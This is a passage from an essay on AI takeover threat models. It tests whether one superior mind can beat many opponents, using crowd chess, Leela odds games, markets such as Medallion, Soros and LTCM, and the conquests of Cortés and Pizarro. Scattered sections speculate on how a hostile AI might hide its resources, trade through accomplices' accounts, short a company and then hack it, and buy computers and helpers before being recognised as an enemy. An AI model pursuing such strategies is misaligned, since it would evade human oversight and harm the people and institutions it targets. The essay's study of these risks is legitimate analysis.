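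| AlphaGo against a team, Go, 26 May 2017 | Five professional champions | Discussion | AlphaGo won in 254 moves |
| Magnus Carlsen against the World, chess, April to May 2025 | About 143,000 people | Online vote, with five coaches | Draw in 32 moves |

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999, Microsoft ran a chess game between Garry Kasparov, the world's highest-rated player, and a team of internet voters called the World. Kasparov had 12 hours for each move, and the World then had 36. Its advisers spent the first 12 writing recommendations, the players spent the next 18 discussing and voting, and Microsoft spent the last six checking the votes. The World played the move with the most votes, even without a majority. An earlier crowd of internet voters had lost easily to Anatoly Karpov in 1996, so Microsoft recruited advisers aged 14 to 19 and opened a discussion forum.

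On the tenth move one of the advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush, found a queen move that nobody had played in a recorded game. She persuaded a second adviser to recommend it too, and it won 53% of the vote. Several moves later, many commentators thought the World's position was at least as good as Kasparov's. Krush then maintained a tree of possible continuations, adding suggestions and refutations posted on the forum. Much stronger players began sending her their ideas. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, including twice when the other three advisers agreed on a different move.

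The World seems to have played well mainly because Krush kept its analysis in a tree that people could build on from move to move, and less because thousands of votes cancelled out one another's errors. A crowd that votes on one move at a time finds it hard to follow a plan, since the majority may not want to continue what an earlier vote prepared. The tree gave voters a common plan, but it also made them more likely to make the same errors. On move 54, in a position that later analysis showed to be a draw, Krush and others on the forum recommended giving up a pawn. Another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, had found a move that would have held the draw, but the voters followed Krush, and from then on Kasparov could force a win.

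The group also had trouble communicating. Krush's advice for move 58 arrived late because of an email mix-up, and the voters chose a weaker move by 49% to 44%, though her move would have lost too. On move 59 somebody stuffed the ballot for a blunder, and Microsoft threw out the votes. After the game, Kasparov revealed that he had been reading the World's forum throughout. An AI that could read the messages of people organising against it would likewise learn what they intended to do.

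Kasparov sometimes consulted two colleagues, and he wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game. A well-organised crowd, made up mostly of far weaker players, came close to drawing with him.

### Carlsen against the World

The crowd that faced Carlsen in 2025 did slightly better, with a draw. Each side had 24 hours per move, and Michigan Public (2025) reported that a popular vote again decided the World's play. They played Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements, so memorised openings are of little use. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) dates the game from 4 April to 20 May. The host, Chess.com, gives the length as 32 moves.

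The World nearly ruined its game on move five, when 35% of voters chose a move that would have lost a piece for nothing. The move fell only 700 votes short of being played, according to *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, Chess.com's own report by TarjeiJS. Players cast 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 a move, so on a typical day only one in nine of those signed up voted. Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, said the team later became more organised and began to look in advance for moves that might lose the game. Carlsen thought he had been a little better early on, but said that after he played some imprecise moves, the World never gave him another chance.

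One draw doesn't show that a crowd is now as strong as Carlsen. He also drew a match of this kind in 2002, against users of a Norwegian news site, when he was 11 and much weaker than he later became. Computers may also have helped the World. An engine (a program that plays chess) on an ordinary phone now plays much better than any human, so a few people who consulted one could have influenced the whole discussion.

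### Why five champions could not beat AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played its team match in Wuzhen, China, against five winners of world titles: Chen Yaoye, Zhou Ruiyang, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue and Tang Weixing. Each side had two and a half hours, followed by three periods of 60 seconds. The five discussed every move while they had time. By one account, Tang played almost alone in the final phase, when there was no time left to talk, and he resigned the game.

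The professionals treated the game as fun, so they may not have played their best. But Ke Jie, the world's top player, was certainly trying when he lost all three of his own games to AlphaGo that week. He lost the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin. AlphaGo chose moves that made a win more likely, regardless of the margin, so the narrow loss doesn't mean he came close to winning.

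The Elo system, which chess players use to rate one another, shows why consultation might help so little. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger player should score 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. With a gap of 1,000 points, the figure is about 99.7%, so the weaker player can expect roughly one point from 300 games. Estimates for such large gaps are uncertain, because players so far apart rarely meet.

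Suppose discussion makes a team 200 points stronger than its best member. Nobody has measured the true figure, but 200 would be a large improvement.

| Best member's rating compared with the opponent's | Expected score alone | Expected score of the team |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points lower | 36% | 64% |
| 400 points lower | 9% | 24% |
| 1,000 points lower | 0.3% | 1% |

An improvement that turns a likely loss into a likely win against a slightly better opponent makes almost no difference against a vastly better one. The World had some chance against Kasparov and Carlsen because the gap in skill was small enough for good organisation to close. The five professionals in Wuzhen had all learned from the same human tradition of Go, so they probably shared many of the errors that AlphaGo exploited, and discussion would have done little to correct them.

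### How much material a better player can give away

A game with an equal start shows which player is better, but not by how much. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an article on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests measuring skill by how few resources a player needs to win. According to the article, Carlsen could start without a rook and still probably beat anyone who isn't a chess master. Chess players call such a handicap "odds".

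Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, to play anyone on the website Lichess at odds, meaning that it starts with some of its pieces missing. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), ordinary versions of the program quickly got worse as they started with fewer pieces, and without its bishops the program made moves as if they were still on the board. The volunteers therefore trained special versions for odds games. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* thinks, but is not certain, that these versions learned by playing against networks that imitate humans.

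Chess programs became much better at playing without a knight. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon, playing with an extra knight, won five of six games against the program Komodo. A later version of Komodo scored three wins, eight draws and ten losses, which Marcogio9 (2024), in *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games*, gives as the best record before Leela in official knight-odds matches against grandmasters at comparable speed. In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, lost to Leela by 14 points to 2 with the same advantage. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the Leela opponents on his home computers, reported the result in a forum post quoted by Father in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

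The table gives some results by handicap and each human's time limit. "3 min + 2 s" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for every move. Leela's operators kept upgrading it, so the rows do not all describe the same version.

| Leela plays without | Human opponent | Human's time | Leela's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | 14 of 16 |
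| A knight | Grandmaster Alex Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 20.5 of 24 |
| A knight | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5 of 8 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 3 min + 2 s | 44.5 of 59 |
| A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 min + 30 s | 22 of 31 |
| A queen, for one enemy knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s | 14 of 34 |
| A queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Bullet (very fast) | Half |

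Xiong was competing for a $300 prize, which Kaufman offered to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed, and that Xiong had a losing record on his first day. Beating the program took more than 70 moves on average, so one extra second per move added about 70 seconds to the human's original 180, or nearly 40% more time to think.

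The Jerusalem games, played in November 2025, allow a better estimate of what time is worth. The Elo formula also works in reverse. A player who scores a fraction *s* of the points has performed

*D* = 400 × log₁₀(*s*/(1 − *s*))

points above the average opponent. Leela's 22 points out of 31 put it 155 points above a field with an average rating of 2166, a performance of 2321. In the blitz games at the same handicap, it scored 44.5 out of 59 against grandmasters who averaged 2714, which works out at 2909. Leela itself played at blitz speed in Jerusalem, so its opponents alone gained from the slower pace. With 90 minutes instead of three, people rated almost 600 points lower could put up a similar fight.

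*Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, a post from the Leela project, explains that extra time helps the weaker player much more than the stronger one. A player good enough to win slow games with an extra knight must therefore be evenly matched with Lc0 at some faster speed. Similarly, a government defending against an AI may gain as much by slowing an attack down as by acquiring more weapons.

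The effect of a material handicap can also be estimated in rating points. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) values a knight at about three pawns in the opening and a rook at about four. It estimates that in slow games Leela would be an even match for a human rated 2600 when it starts without a knight, and for one rated 2400 when it starts without a rook. At this level, giving up one more pawn's worth of material therefore lowers the rating of the human Leela can match by about 200 points, enough to turn an even match into one that the human wins by about three points to one. The rate can't stay constant, however, because at some point the stronger side has too little material left to win, since even a perfect player can't checkmate with only a king.

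These handicaps are all small compared with the one an AI would face at the start of a takeover. Each side in chess begins with 39 points of material besides its king, by the traditional count of 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. Without its queen, Leela still has 30 points, or 77%. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* includes games in which Leela gave up its queen and both rooks, leaving it with about half its material, but the author thinks the statistics are biased in Leela's favour. An AI project that began with 0.1% of world output would be at a far greater disadvantage, at least until it could steal, buy or borrow more.

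Leela also wins these games because people make mistakes. With a rook missing, it would lose to perfect play. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler points out that in odds games, finding the best move matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that the stronger side may even sacrifice more pawns to do so. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat Leela at rook odds had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by another strong engine, and some who lost scored over 90%. The winners usually simplified the position, which left them fewer chances to make mistakes.

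The organisers in Jerusalem took care to prevent cheating, because players with an extra rook and a strong engine of their own could have won easily. A defender with more resources and equally good advice is therefore in a much stronger position than any human in the table. However, Leela usually allowed a draw by repetition when it was far behind, and Kaufman's challengers found such draws fairly easy to get. The challengers wanted to win a prize, but a draw might be good enough for people resisting a takeover.

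### When a human partner stopped helping

Computers took a long time to overtake people at chess. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that in 1968 the chess master David Levy bet AI researchers that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1985 Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and beat them all. He beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 but lost the rematch in 1997.

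Kasparov responded by promoting "centaur" chess, in which a human and a computer play as a team, and argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that such teams were stronger than the best computer alone. At first he had good evidence. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov's own game against the World shows that people could still add to a computer's analysis in 1999. The World's engines were useful for much of the game, but in the final endgame they began to give worthless suggestions, and the forum had to do most of the analysis itself.

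*AI is Not Normal Technology* says the human became useless around 2013, but gives no evidence for the date. Establishing one would take a series of games between teams and the same engines playing alone. There is not much doubt that the human became useless at some point, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept this too.

A human partner can change a chess engine's play only by overruling some of its moves. If a good change gains as much as a bad one loses, overruling them helps only when the human is right more than half the time. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares the engines of 1985 and 2015. A moderately strong amateur might have beaten the 1985 engine, and could have noticed habits such as moving the queen too often. The 2015 engine was efficient relative to its users, so their corrections would usually have made its play worse.

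In an exhibition Go game in Wuzhen, on the same day as the team match, the professionals Gu Li and Lian Xiao played each other, each sharing his side's moves with a copy of AlphaGo. After move 198, Gu Li's copy proposed to resign. He refused, and his side resigned 22 moves later.

Chess therefore counts against the idea that people with AI will always outperform AI alone. But a team whose human adds nothing still plays as well as its engine, so people could match a hostile AI if they had an equally good one they could trust. Chess can't show whether they could trust it, because a chess engine has no reason to play badly for its owner.

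### Where the world differs from a board

Some differences between games and a struggle for power would favour an AI. Chess players take turns, whereas an AI that thinks and acts quickly could do many things before its opponents responded once. Even a weak chess player who could always make two moves in a row would be very hard to beat. Chess players also see the whole board, so Leela can't hide a rook or disguise an attack as a friendly move. An AI could conceal its resources and whom it had recruited, although its human opponents could keep secrets too.

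In chess, the weaker player also knows from the rules every move that the stronger one can make. Kasparov's opponents failed to see how good some of his moves were, but they always knew those moves were legal. An AI that invented a new weapon or found an unknown flaw in widely used software would make moves that its opponents didn't know existed. Its advantage in thinking could then be worth more than it is at chess.

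Practice is much easier in games than in a takeover. A chess program can simulate as many games as its owners can pay for, and the pieces move exactly as they do in real games. By December 2025 the Leela odds programs had also played more than a million games against opponents on Lichess, and losing did them no harm. An AI planning a takeover could test some of its methods on copies of real software, but it would have no accurate copy of a government or an army to practise against. If it tested a method on a real one and failed, people might shut it down.

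Chess players can't add pieces to the board, except by promoting a pawn that reaches the far side. In a real conflict, both sides can build factories, hire people and find allies. A side that starts with most of the world's industry can replace its losses more easily, provided it realises in time that it is under attack. An AI could try to win over some of its opponents' people, whereas a chess player can't recruit the other side's pieces. Its opponents could change the rules by passing emergency laws, disconnecting networks or cutting off the electricity to the computers it runs on.

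## Financial markets as a test of one mind against many

Financial markets are closer to a real struggle for power than chess is, but profits and losses still show fairly clearly who judged better. Anyone who trades shares in a large company competes with thousands of professionals at once, so a trader who keeps winning has beaten a very large group.

### How private knowledge gets into prices

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an imaginary market in which nobody in finance has heard of Super Mario, Nintendo's video game hero, and a Nintendo share costs a dollar. One hedge fund then learns about him and rushes to buy shares. To get more, it has to offer their owners more money, so the price rises until buying no longer looks profitable. The fund has made money, and the price now reflects its knowledge, which therefore affects people who still know nothing about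 Mario. Prices spread knowledge this way in Hayek's account too, but this example also shows who gets paid for supplying it.

A market can be much harder to beat than a crowd that votes. Someone who knows nothing has as much say in a vote as an expert, but in a market, confident people can trade more, and those who are often wrong lose money and have less to trade with. A few well-informed traders with enough money can correct a price that hundreds of others have got wrong.

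This works best in a liquid market, where people can trade large amounts quickly and cheaply. Anyone who spots an error there can profit from correcting it without permission, whereas the critics of the Bank of Japan had to wait for an election. Traders compete to be first by milliseconds. Guessing tomorrow's price of a heavily traded share is therefore probably the hardest version of the institution bar, but it is not impossible. According to the same website, some friends of Yudkowsky and Soares made good money by foreseeing how Covid lockdowns would affect share prices.

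### Why prices can't be perfect

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz showed that some people must be able to beat the market. They considered a risky asset whose return has one part, *θ*, that traders can learn by paying a cost *k*, and another, *ε*, that nobody can learn. Traders who don't pay see only the price. If the price revealed *θ* completely, those who had paid would do no better than those who hadn't, so they would stop paying. But if everyone stopped, the price would reveal nothing about *θ* and someone would gain by paying again, so the market could never reach a stable state.

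Random variation in the supply of the asset solves the problem. Traders who see only a high price can't tell whether others have had good news or the asset is just scarce. The market settles at the point where the informed traders' extra gains cover what they paid for their information. The share of that information which the price fails to reveal is then

1 − *ρ*² = (e^(2*ak*) − 1)/*n*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between the price and *θ*, *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and *n* is the variance of *θ* divided by the variance of *ε*. Suppose that half the variation in the return is knowable, so that *n* is 1, and that 2*ak* is 0.1. The price then leaves out about 10.5% of what informed traders know. If the cost of information halves, it leaves out only about 5%.

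If AI makes research cheaper for every investor, prices will therefore reflect more information and leave less for any one system to discover. An AI that could do research much more cheaply than everyone else might still earn a great deal, but the formula can't be used to estimate how much, because it assumes each trader is too small to move the price.

### Medallion

Renaissance Technologies, founded in 1982 by the mathematician and former code-breaker Jim Simons, has beaten markets more convincingly than any other investor that we know of. *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) reports that the firm's Medallion fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years. According to CXO Advisory, the average after fees was 39%. These figures come from a journalist's book about Simons, and the firm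 declined to comment on them to Whyte.

The finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated what $100 would have become over those 31 years. In American shares, it would have grown to $1,910. An investor who picked the better of shares and safe government bills every month would have ended with $331,288. At Medallion's returns before fees, the $100 would have become almost $400 million. Perfect foresight about one large question each month was therefore worth far less than a slight advantage on an enormous number of small ones.

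That advantage was very small. A former co-chief executive reportedly told a friend that Medallion was right on 50.75% of its trades. If trades are independent and wins and losses are the same size, a trader with that record has about a 93% chance of being ahead after 10,000 trades and is almost certain to be ahead after a million. Medallion holds thousands of positions at once, some for up to a week or two. It also borrows heavily, which multiplies its gains.

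Machines did much of Medallion's thinking long before language models existed, so the fund is already a partial example of AI beating a market. According to The Economist's *How Jim Simons became the most successful investor of all time*, a fellow mathematician persuaded Simons to let an algorithm look for patterns and to trade on them even when nobody understood why they worked. People still had to build and correct the system. It struggled for months to make money from shares, until a young programmer noticed that a colleague had typed in a fixed number where the program needed the current level of the stock market.

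Medallion outsmarted other traders' pricing over short periods, but its strategy could handle only a limited amount of money. The fund has been closed to outside money since 1993. Between 2010 and 2018 it returned more than 29% after fees every year, yet stayed at about $10 billion because it paid out its profits. A fund of that size that reinvested all its profits and grew by 39% a year would pass $7 trillion in 20 years. Renaissance also runs funds for outsiders, which hold their positions for longer, but two of them gained only 8.5% and 3.2% in 2018, when Medallion gained 76%.

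### Why a bigger bet earns less

A fund can't simply put more money into a good idea, because a large order moves the price against whoever places it. If somebody buys or sells *Q* dollars' worth of a share, the average effect on its price is roughly

*cσ*√(*Q*/*V*),

where *V* is the value of all trading in that share in a day, *σ* is its daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price change) and *c* is a constant close to 1. This is the square-root law of price impact. A trader who expects the share to gain a fraction *α* therefore expects a profit of

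*αQ* − *cσQ*^1.5/√*V*.

Profit is greatest when *Q* equals *V*(2*α*/3*cσ*)². If the edge (*α*) is 1%, daily volatility (*σ*) is 2%, *c* is 1 and daily trading (*V*) is $1 billion, then *Q* is about $111 million.

| Position | Gain from the edge | Cost of moving the price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| $50 million | $500,000 | $224,000 | $276,000 |
| $111 million | $1.11 million | $741,000 | $370,000 |
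| $250 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | 0 |
| $500 million | $5 million | $7.07 million | −$2.07 million |

Even at the most profitable position size, the trader's own effect on the price takes away two-thirds of the gain. A better prediction helps much more than a bigger budget, because the highest possible profit rises with the cube of the edge. With an edge of 2%, the trader could make about $3 million on a position of $444 million. With an edge of 0.1%, the most profitable position is about $1.1 million and earns $370.

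The best evidence for the square-root law comes from Japan. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, studied the orders of every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. The law predicts that an order's impact on the price rises with its size to the power of 0.5. They measured an average exponent of 0.489 across more than 2,000 datasets for individual shares, and 0.493 across 1,293 active traders. Trading slowly doesn't seem to reduce the impact. According to *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which uses the same data, the impact depends on the size of an order and not on how long the trader takes to complete it.

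The constant *c* is less certain. It averaged 0.84 across shares and 1.50 across traders in Sato and Kanazawa's data, which would put the best profit in the example anywhere from about $160,000 to $520,000. For very small orders, impact rises roughly in proportion to size, and other markets may differ from Tokyo. The law also describes averages, so a single order can do much better or worse. The profit formula is cruder still, because it prices every share at the final price, although the first shares cost less, and ignores the cost of selling them.

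A trader can avoid much of this cost by trading on many different ideas. Medallion made $100 billion in trading profits from 1988 to 2019, or roughly $13 million per trading day. About 35 trades a day would earn that much if each had a 1% edge in a share like the one in the example. An AI running thousands of copies of itself could search thousands of markets in the same way. But if the copies all traded on the same pattern, their trades would together amount to one very large order.

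### Soros and the Bank of England

In 1992 Britain belonged to the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, in which governments kept their currencies within narrow bands against one another. The Bank of England therefore had to buy pounds whenever the price fell to a fixed floor. This removed the usual limit on a large bet, because as long as the Bank kept buying, a trader could sell billions of pounds without driving down the price.

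The investor George Soros thought the pound was overpriced and that the Bank of England would have to stop supporting it. His fund borrowed pounds and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. ForexLive's *Trading inspiration go for the jugular* (2014) cites an account in which he raised this bet from $1.5 billion to $10 billion, while The Independent, citing Forbes magazine, put it at $7 billion. On 16 September 1992, the Bank spent $22 billion of its reserves in a few hours. The government raised interest rates from 10% to 12%, announced a rise to 15%, and gave up defending the pound that evening. The pound fell, and Soros made about $1 billion.

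He could not have done this alone. Even if he had sold the full $10 billion that day, others must have sold more than half of what the Bank bought. The world's currency markets were by then trading $880 billion a day, according to the economist Alain Naef in *Britain's Last Currency Crisis*. Naef believes that a remark by Helmut Schlesinger, the president of Germany's central bank, set off the rush. On the evening before the crisis, news agencies reported Schlesinger's view that a wider change in exchange rates would have been better. Until then, Naef's measure of pressure on the pound had been fairly calm. His statistical model suggests that the pressure would have stayed far lower without the remark, though he warns that such estimates are uncertain.

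Soros also had help forming his opinion. He had talked to Schlesinger at a meeting in Basel eight days earlier and left convinced that the pound would soon fall. He judged correctly that the British government wouldn't accept the high interest rates needed to defend the currency, because they would have hurt homeowners during a recession. This was a political judgment, and talking to Schlesinger may have helped him more than any amount of calculation.

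France faced much the same attack a few days later and kept its exchange rate. Its central bank spent $35 billion between 17 and 25 September, over 50% more than Britain had. French voters had narrowly approved the next stage of European integration on 20 September, the government was more committed to its exchange rate than Britain's had been, and Germany gave France more support. The bank bought back its reserves within 23 trading days and made a profit of more than a billion francs. The speculators had enough money to test either government's promise to defend its currency, but they could break that promise only if the government was unwilling to do what keeping it required.

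### Long-Term Capital Management

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management failed even though many of its judgments were probably right. It began trading in 1994 under John Meriwether, a famous bond trader, and its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1997 for work on valuing financial contracts. The fund looked for pairs of nearly identical bonds with slightly different prices. It bought the cheaper bond, sold the more expensive one short and waited for the prices to meet. It earned over 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996.

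The price differences were tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.7 billion of its own capital and $125 billion of assets. A loss of less than 4% on those assets would have wiped it out. In August Russia defaulted on some of its debt, and frightened investors around the world sold assets that seemed risky and bought the safest bonds they could find. The fund had usually bet the other way, and the price gaps it expected to close widened.

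Other firms had made similar bets and were selling too, which moved prices further. The fund's positions were so large that it couldn't sell them without adding to its losses, and traders who knew about them could profit from its distress. It lost over $4 billion in a few months. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought its main creditors together, and 14 banks and brokers put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund. They later got their money back with a small profit, which suggests many of the original trades would have worked if the fund had been able to wait.

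The fund had spotted mispricing among similar bonds, but it depended on lenders who could lose patience before prices corrected. Arbital advises being suspicious of anyone who makes steady money from selling options in some straightforward way, and compares this to "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller". A better forecaster than Merton and Scholes might have borrowed less and survived. But borrowing less would have reduced profits in the good years, so caution also limits how fast a better forecaster can build wealth.

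### AI systems trading real money

Most impressive claims about AI traders come from back-tests, which run a strategy on past prices to see how it would have done. These are especially unreliable for language models, because their training data may include what happened next. A model asked today how it would have traded in March 2020 has already been trained on accounts of that month (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) shows a simulated portfolio that trades on news headlines from 2022 onwards, with and without trading costs. Testing a model only on news from after its training can avoid the problem of hindsight. But simulated orders never reach the market, so other traders can't react to them.

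The most public tests with real money are the Alpha Arena contests, which the startup Nof1 has run since late 2025. In the first, six language models each received $10,000 and traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks under the same instructions. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives their final balances.

| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
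| Qwen3 Max (Alibaba) | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok (xAI) | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $4,126 | −59% |

Together they lost almost 30% of the money. The next round entered eight models in four contests trading American technology shares, again for two weeks. These models lost about a third of their capital, and only six of the 32 results showed a profit. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) reports that four of those six belonged to one model, Grok 4.20, which gained 12% on average. Four profitable results are more interesting than a single win, but all four contests involved the same kind of shares over a short period, so one lucky view of the market could have helped in all of them.

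Luck can easily produce a winner when many models compete. If eight models each had a one-in-five chance of making money by luck, independently of one another, at least one would do so about 83% of the time. ThinkAdvisor describes a survey of 11 such contests. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two of them. The models often traded too much and chose the wrong size for their bets. Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418, given identical instructions.

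Language models do better at narrower tasks. In one benchmark, ChatGPT was given access to company filings and analysts' forecasts, and it correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. Trading on these predictions would not necessarily have made money, since share prices may already have reflected the information it used.

These results are weak evidence about the best AI available now, because developers have since released stronger models and the contestants had neither the data nor the fast trading systems of a large hedge fund. Successful traders also have good reason to keep quiet. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* that results so far are "indistinguishable from random", but he expects anyone who finds a working method to hide it.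 We can therefore conclude from public results that an ordinary language model with a trading account doesn't beat the market, but not whether some firm already owns a system that does.

### Wealth, influence and control

An AI that traded as well as Medallion would become rich. Medallion's average trading profit was about $3.2 billion a year. At 50 cents an hour for each copy, the rough estimate of computing costs used earlier, this would pay for over 700,000 copies running continuously. The AI could also hire people, rent buildings and buy companies. But it would still be small compared with the world economy. Medallion's total profits over three decades equal about a thousandth of what the world produces in one year.

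An AI would also struggle to trade on that scale in secret. Traders need accounts, and exchanges record who placed each order. Sato and Kanazawa used such records to study every trader in Tokyo. Early in his career, Simons nearly cornered the market in Maine potatoes by accident, and only realised when regulators reprimanded him. An AI might spread its trades across many accounts in other people's names, but each accomplice could report it or keep the money.

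A trader can sometimes gain influence as well, as Soros did. He helped force a government to abandon a central policy, but he had no say in what replaced it. An AI could look for similar promises that governments can't afford to keep. It could also create its own opportunities, for instance by betting against a company's shares and then breaking into the company's computers. This would need no special skill at forecasting, though investigators routinely check who traded before such an event.

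Gaining control through a market is much harder than making money in one, because no one in the market is trying to destroy the winner. Buyers and sellers deal with a clever trader as long as the price suits them. A market price doesn't choose between strategies, as Arbital notes, and it can't cut off the trader's electricity. The banks and governments behind the market can, and most financial wealth consists of promises that they keep. Long-Term Capital Management's partners lost control of their fund within weeks once their creditors stepped in. In an open conflict, a government could freeze an AI's accounts in an afternoon, so the AI would do better to spend its profits on computers and helpers before anyone knew it was an enemy.

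## Historical conquests by small groups

Conquerors, unlike traders, face armed opposition, yet a few have seized states with thousands of times more people than they had soldiers. Daniel Kokotajlo had argued in 2019 that a modest technological lead might be decisive. His 2020 piece for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, describes three expeditions of the early 16th century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and brought down the Aztec Empire, which had several million subjects, in a little over two years. Francisco Pizarro began his conquest of the larger Inca Empire with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513.

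Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the region's resources, knows little about the region and is divided by infighting. It needs better technology and more strategic and diplomatic skill than its opponents, but the advantage doesn't have to be large. An AI might therefore take over without inventing anything as exotic as microscopic robots. Better software for drones, espionage and propaganda could be enough, and the AI's side might consist largely of people who take its advice.

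Kokotajlo was answering a view he had heard from Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, among others, that whoever takes over the world must first have more power than the rest of the world combined. In one version of the argument, China is far more capable than any single person and still can't take over the world, so an AI would have to surpass the most capable human by an enormous margin. The disagreement affects risk estimates. Kokotajlo cites a report in which Joe Carlsmith gives a hostile AI only a 40% chance of taking over, even if it has already escaped, sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage.

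Kokotajlo argues that weapons alone don't explain the conquests. He imagines that Cortés had trained 500 local warriors to use his equipment and then left. The warriors would have known the country far better than Cortés did, but Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that they would have lacked the Spaniards' experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and Portugal had spent over a century taking ports and building forts along the African coast.

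Albuquerque matters to the argument because neither plague nor civil war helped him, and his enemies sometimes had more cannons. But he took ports without conquering the empires behind them. One reader pointed out that a single ship could carry as many supplies as about 4,000 horses, so whoever controlled the sea could feed his own forts and starve his enemies' forts. The Portuguese also had much stronger warships than anyone else in the region, which gave them a large advantage where they most needed it. Kokotajlo replied that at least one of the ports, Malacca, was a state in its own right, with a much bigger army than Albuquerque's.

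### Pizarro in Peru

The Inca Empire had between 12 and 16 million people when Pizarro first reached its northern coast in about 1528. Around that time an epidemic killed the emperor, Huayna Capac, and his heir. Two of the emperor's other sons, Atahualpa and Huáscar, went to war over the throne. When Pizarro returned to conquer the country, he found the coastal town of Tumbes in ruins. Two local boys he had taught Spanish told him about the disease and the war, so he knew early that the empire was divided.

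Atahualpa had just won the war and was camped outside the town of Cajamarca with perhaps 80,000 troops. He had sent a warrior, Cinquinchara, to travel with the Spaniards and report on them. Cinquinchara concluded they were ordinary men, because they ate, drank and worked no miracles, and he advised trapping them in their sleeping quarters and burning them to death. Atahualpa let them come instead. According to Spanish chronicles, he planned to kill most of them and keep a weaponsmith, a horseman and a barber who seemed able to make people younger.

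Pizarro arrived on 15 November 1532 with 106 foot soldiers, 62 horsemen, four small cannons and a dozen guns, and invited Atahualpa to meet him in the town square the next day. Atahualpa left his army outside and came with about 6,000 attendants, who carried no real weapons. The Spaniards hid in the buildings around the square. After a friar demanded that the emperor accept Christianity and the authority of the Spanish king, they opened fire and charged on horseback. They killed about 2,000 people, apparently lost no soldiers, and took Atahualpa prisoner. The army outside fled without attacking.

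A reader of Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020, cited Jared Diamond's view that the Spaniards won partly by doing things outside the Inca frame of reference, such as inviting the emperor Atahualpa to talk and then kidnapping him. That would fit Arbital's claim that people guard only against methods they can imagine. But Huáscar's troops had captured Atahualpa at a festival during the civil war, though he escaped, and he was planning a trap of his own for the Spaniards. He probably knew that someone might try to seize him but didn't believe that 168 Spaniards would dare.

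Pizarro used his prisoner, Atahualpa, to keep the Inca generals from attacking. He collected a roomful of gold as ransom but still had Atahualpa strangled in mid-1533. By then Pizarro's partner, Diego de Almagro, had brought 150 more men and 50 horses. Peoples whom the Inca had conquered also joined the Spaniards. The Cañari wanted revenge because Atahualpa had devastated their lands during the civil war, and the Chachapoya wanted independence.

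| Date | Spaniards | Indigenous allies | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1532 | 168 | A few Cañari chiefs, who watched | Capture of Atahualpa |
| November 1533 | 300 to 500 | More than 40,000 | Capture of Cuzco, the capital |
| 1535 | More than 3,000 | About 150,000 | Occupation of the country |

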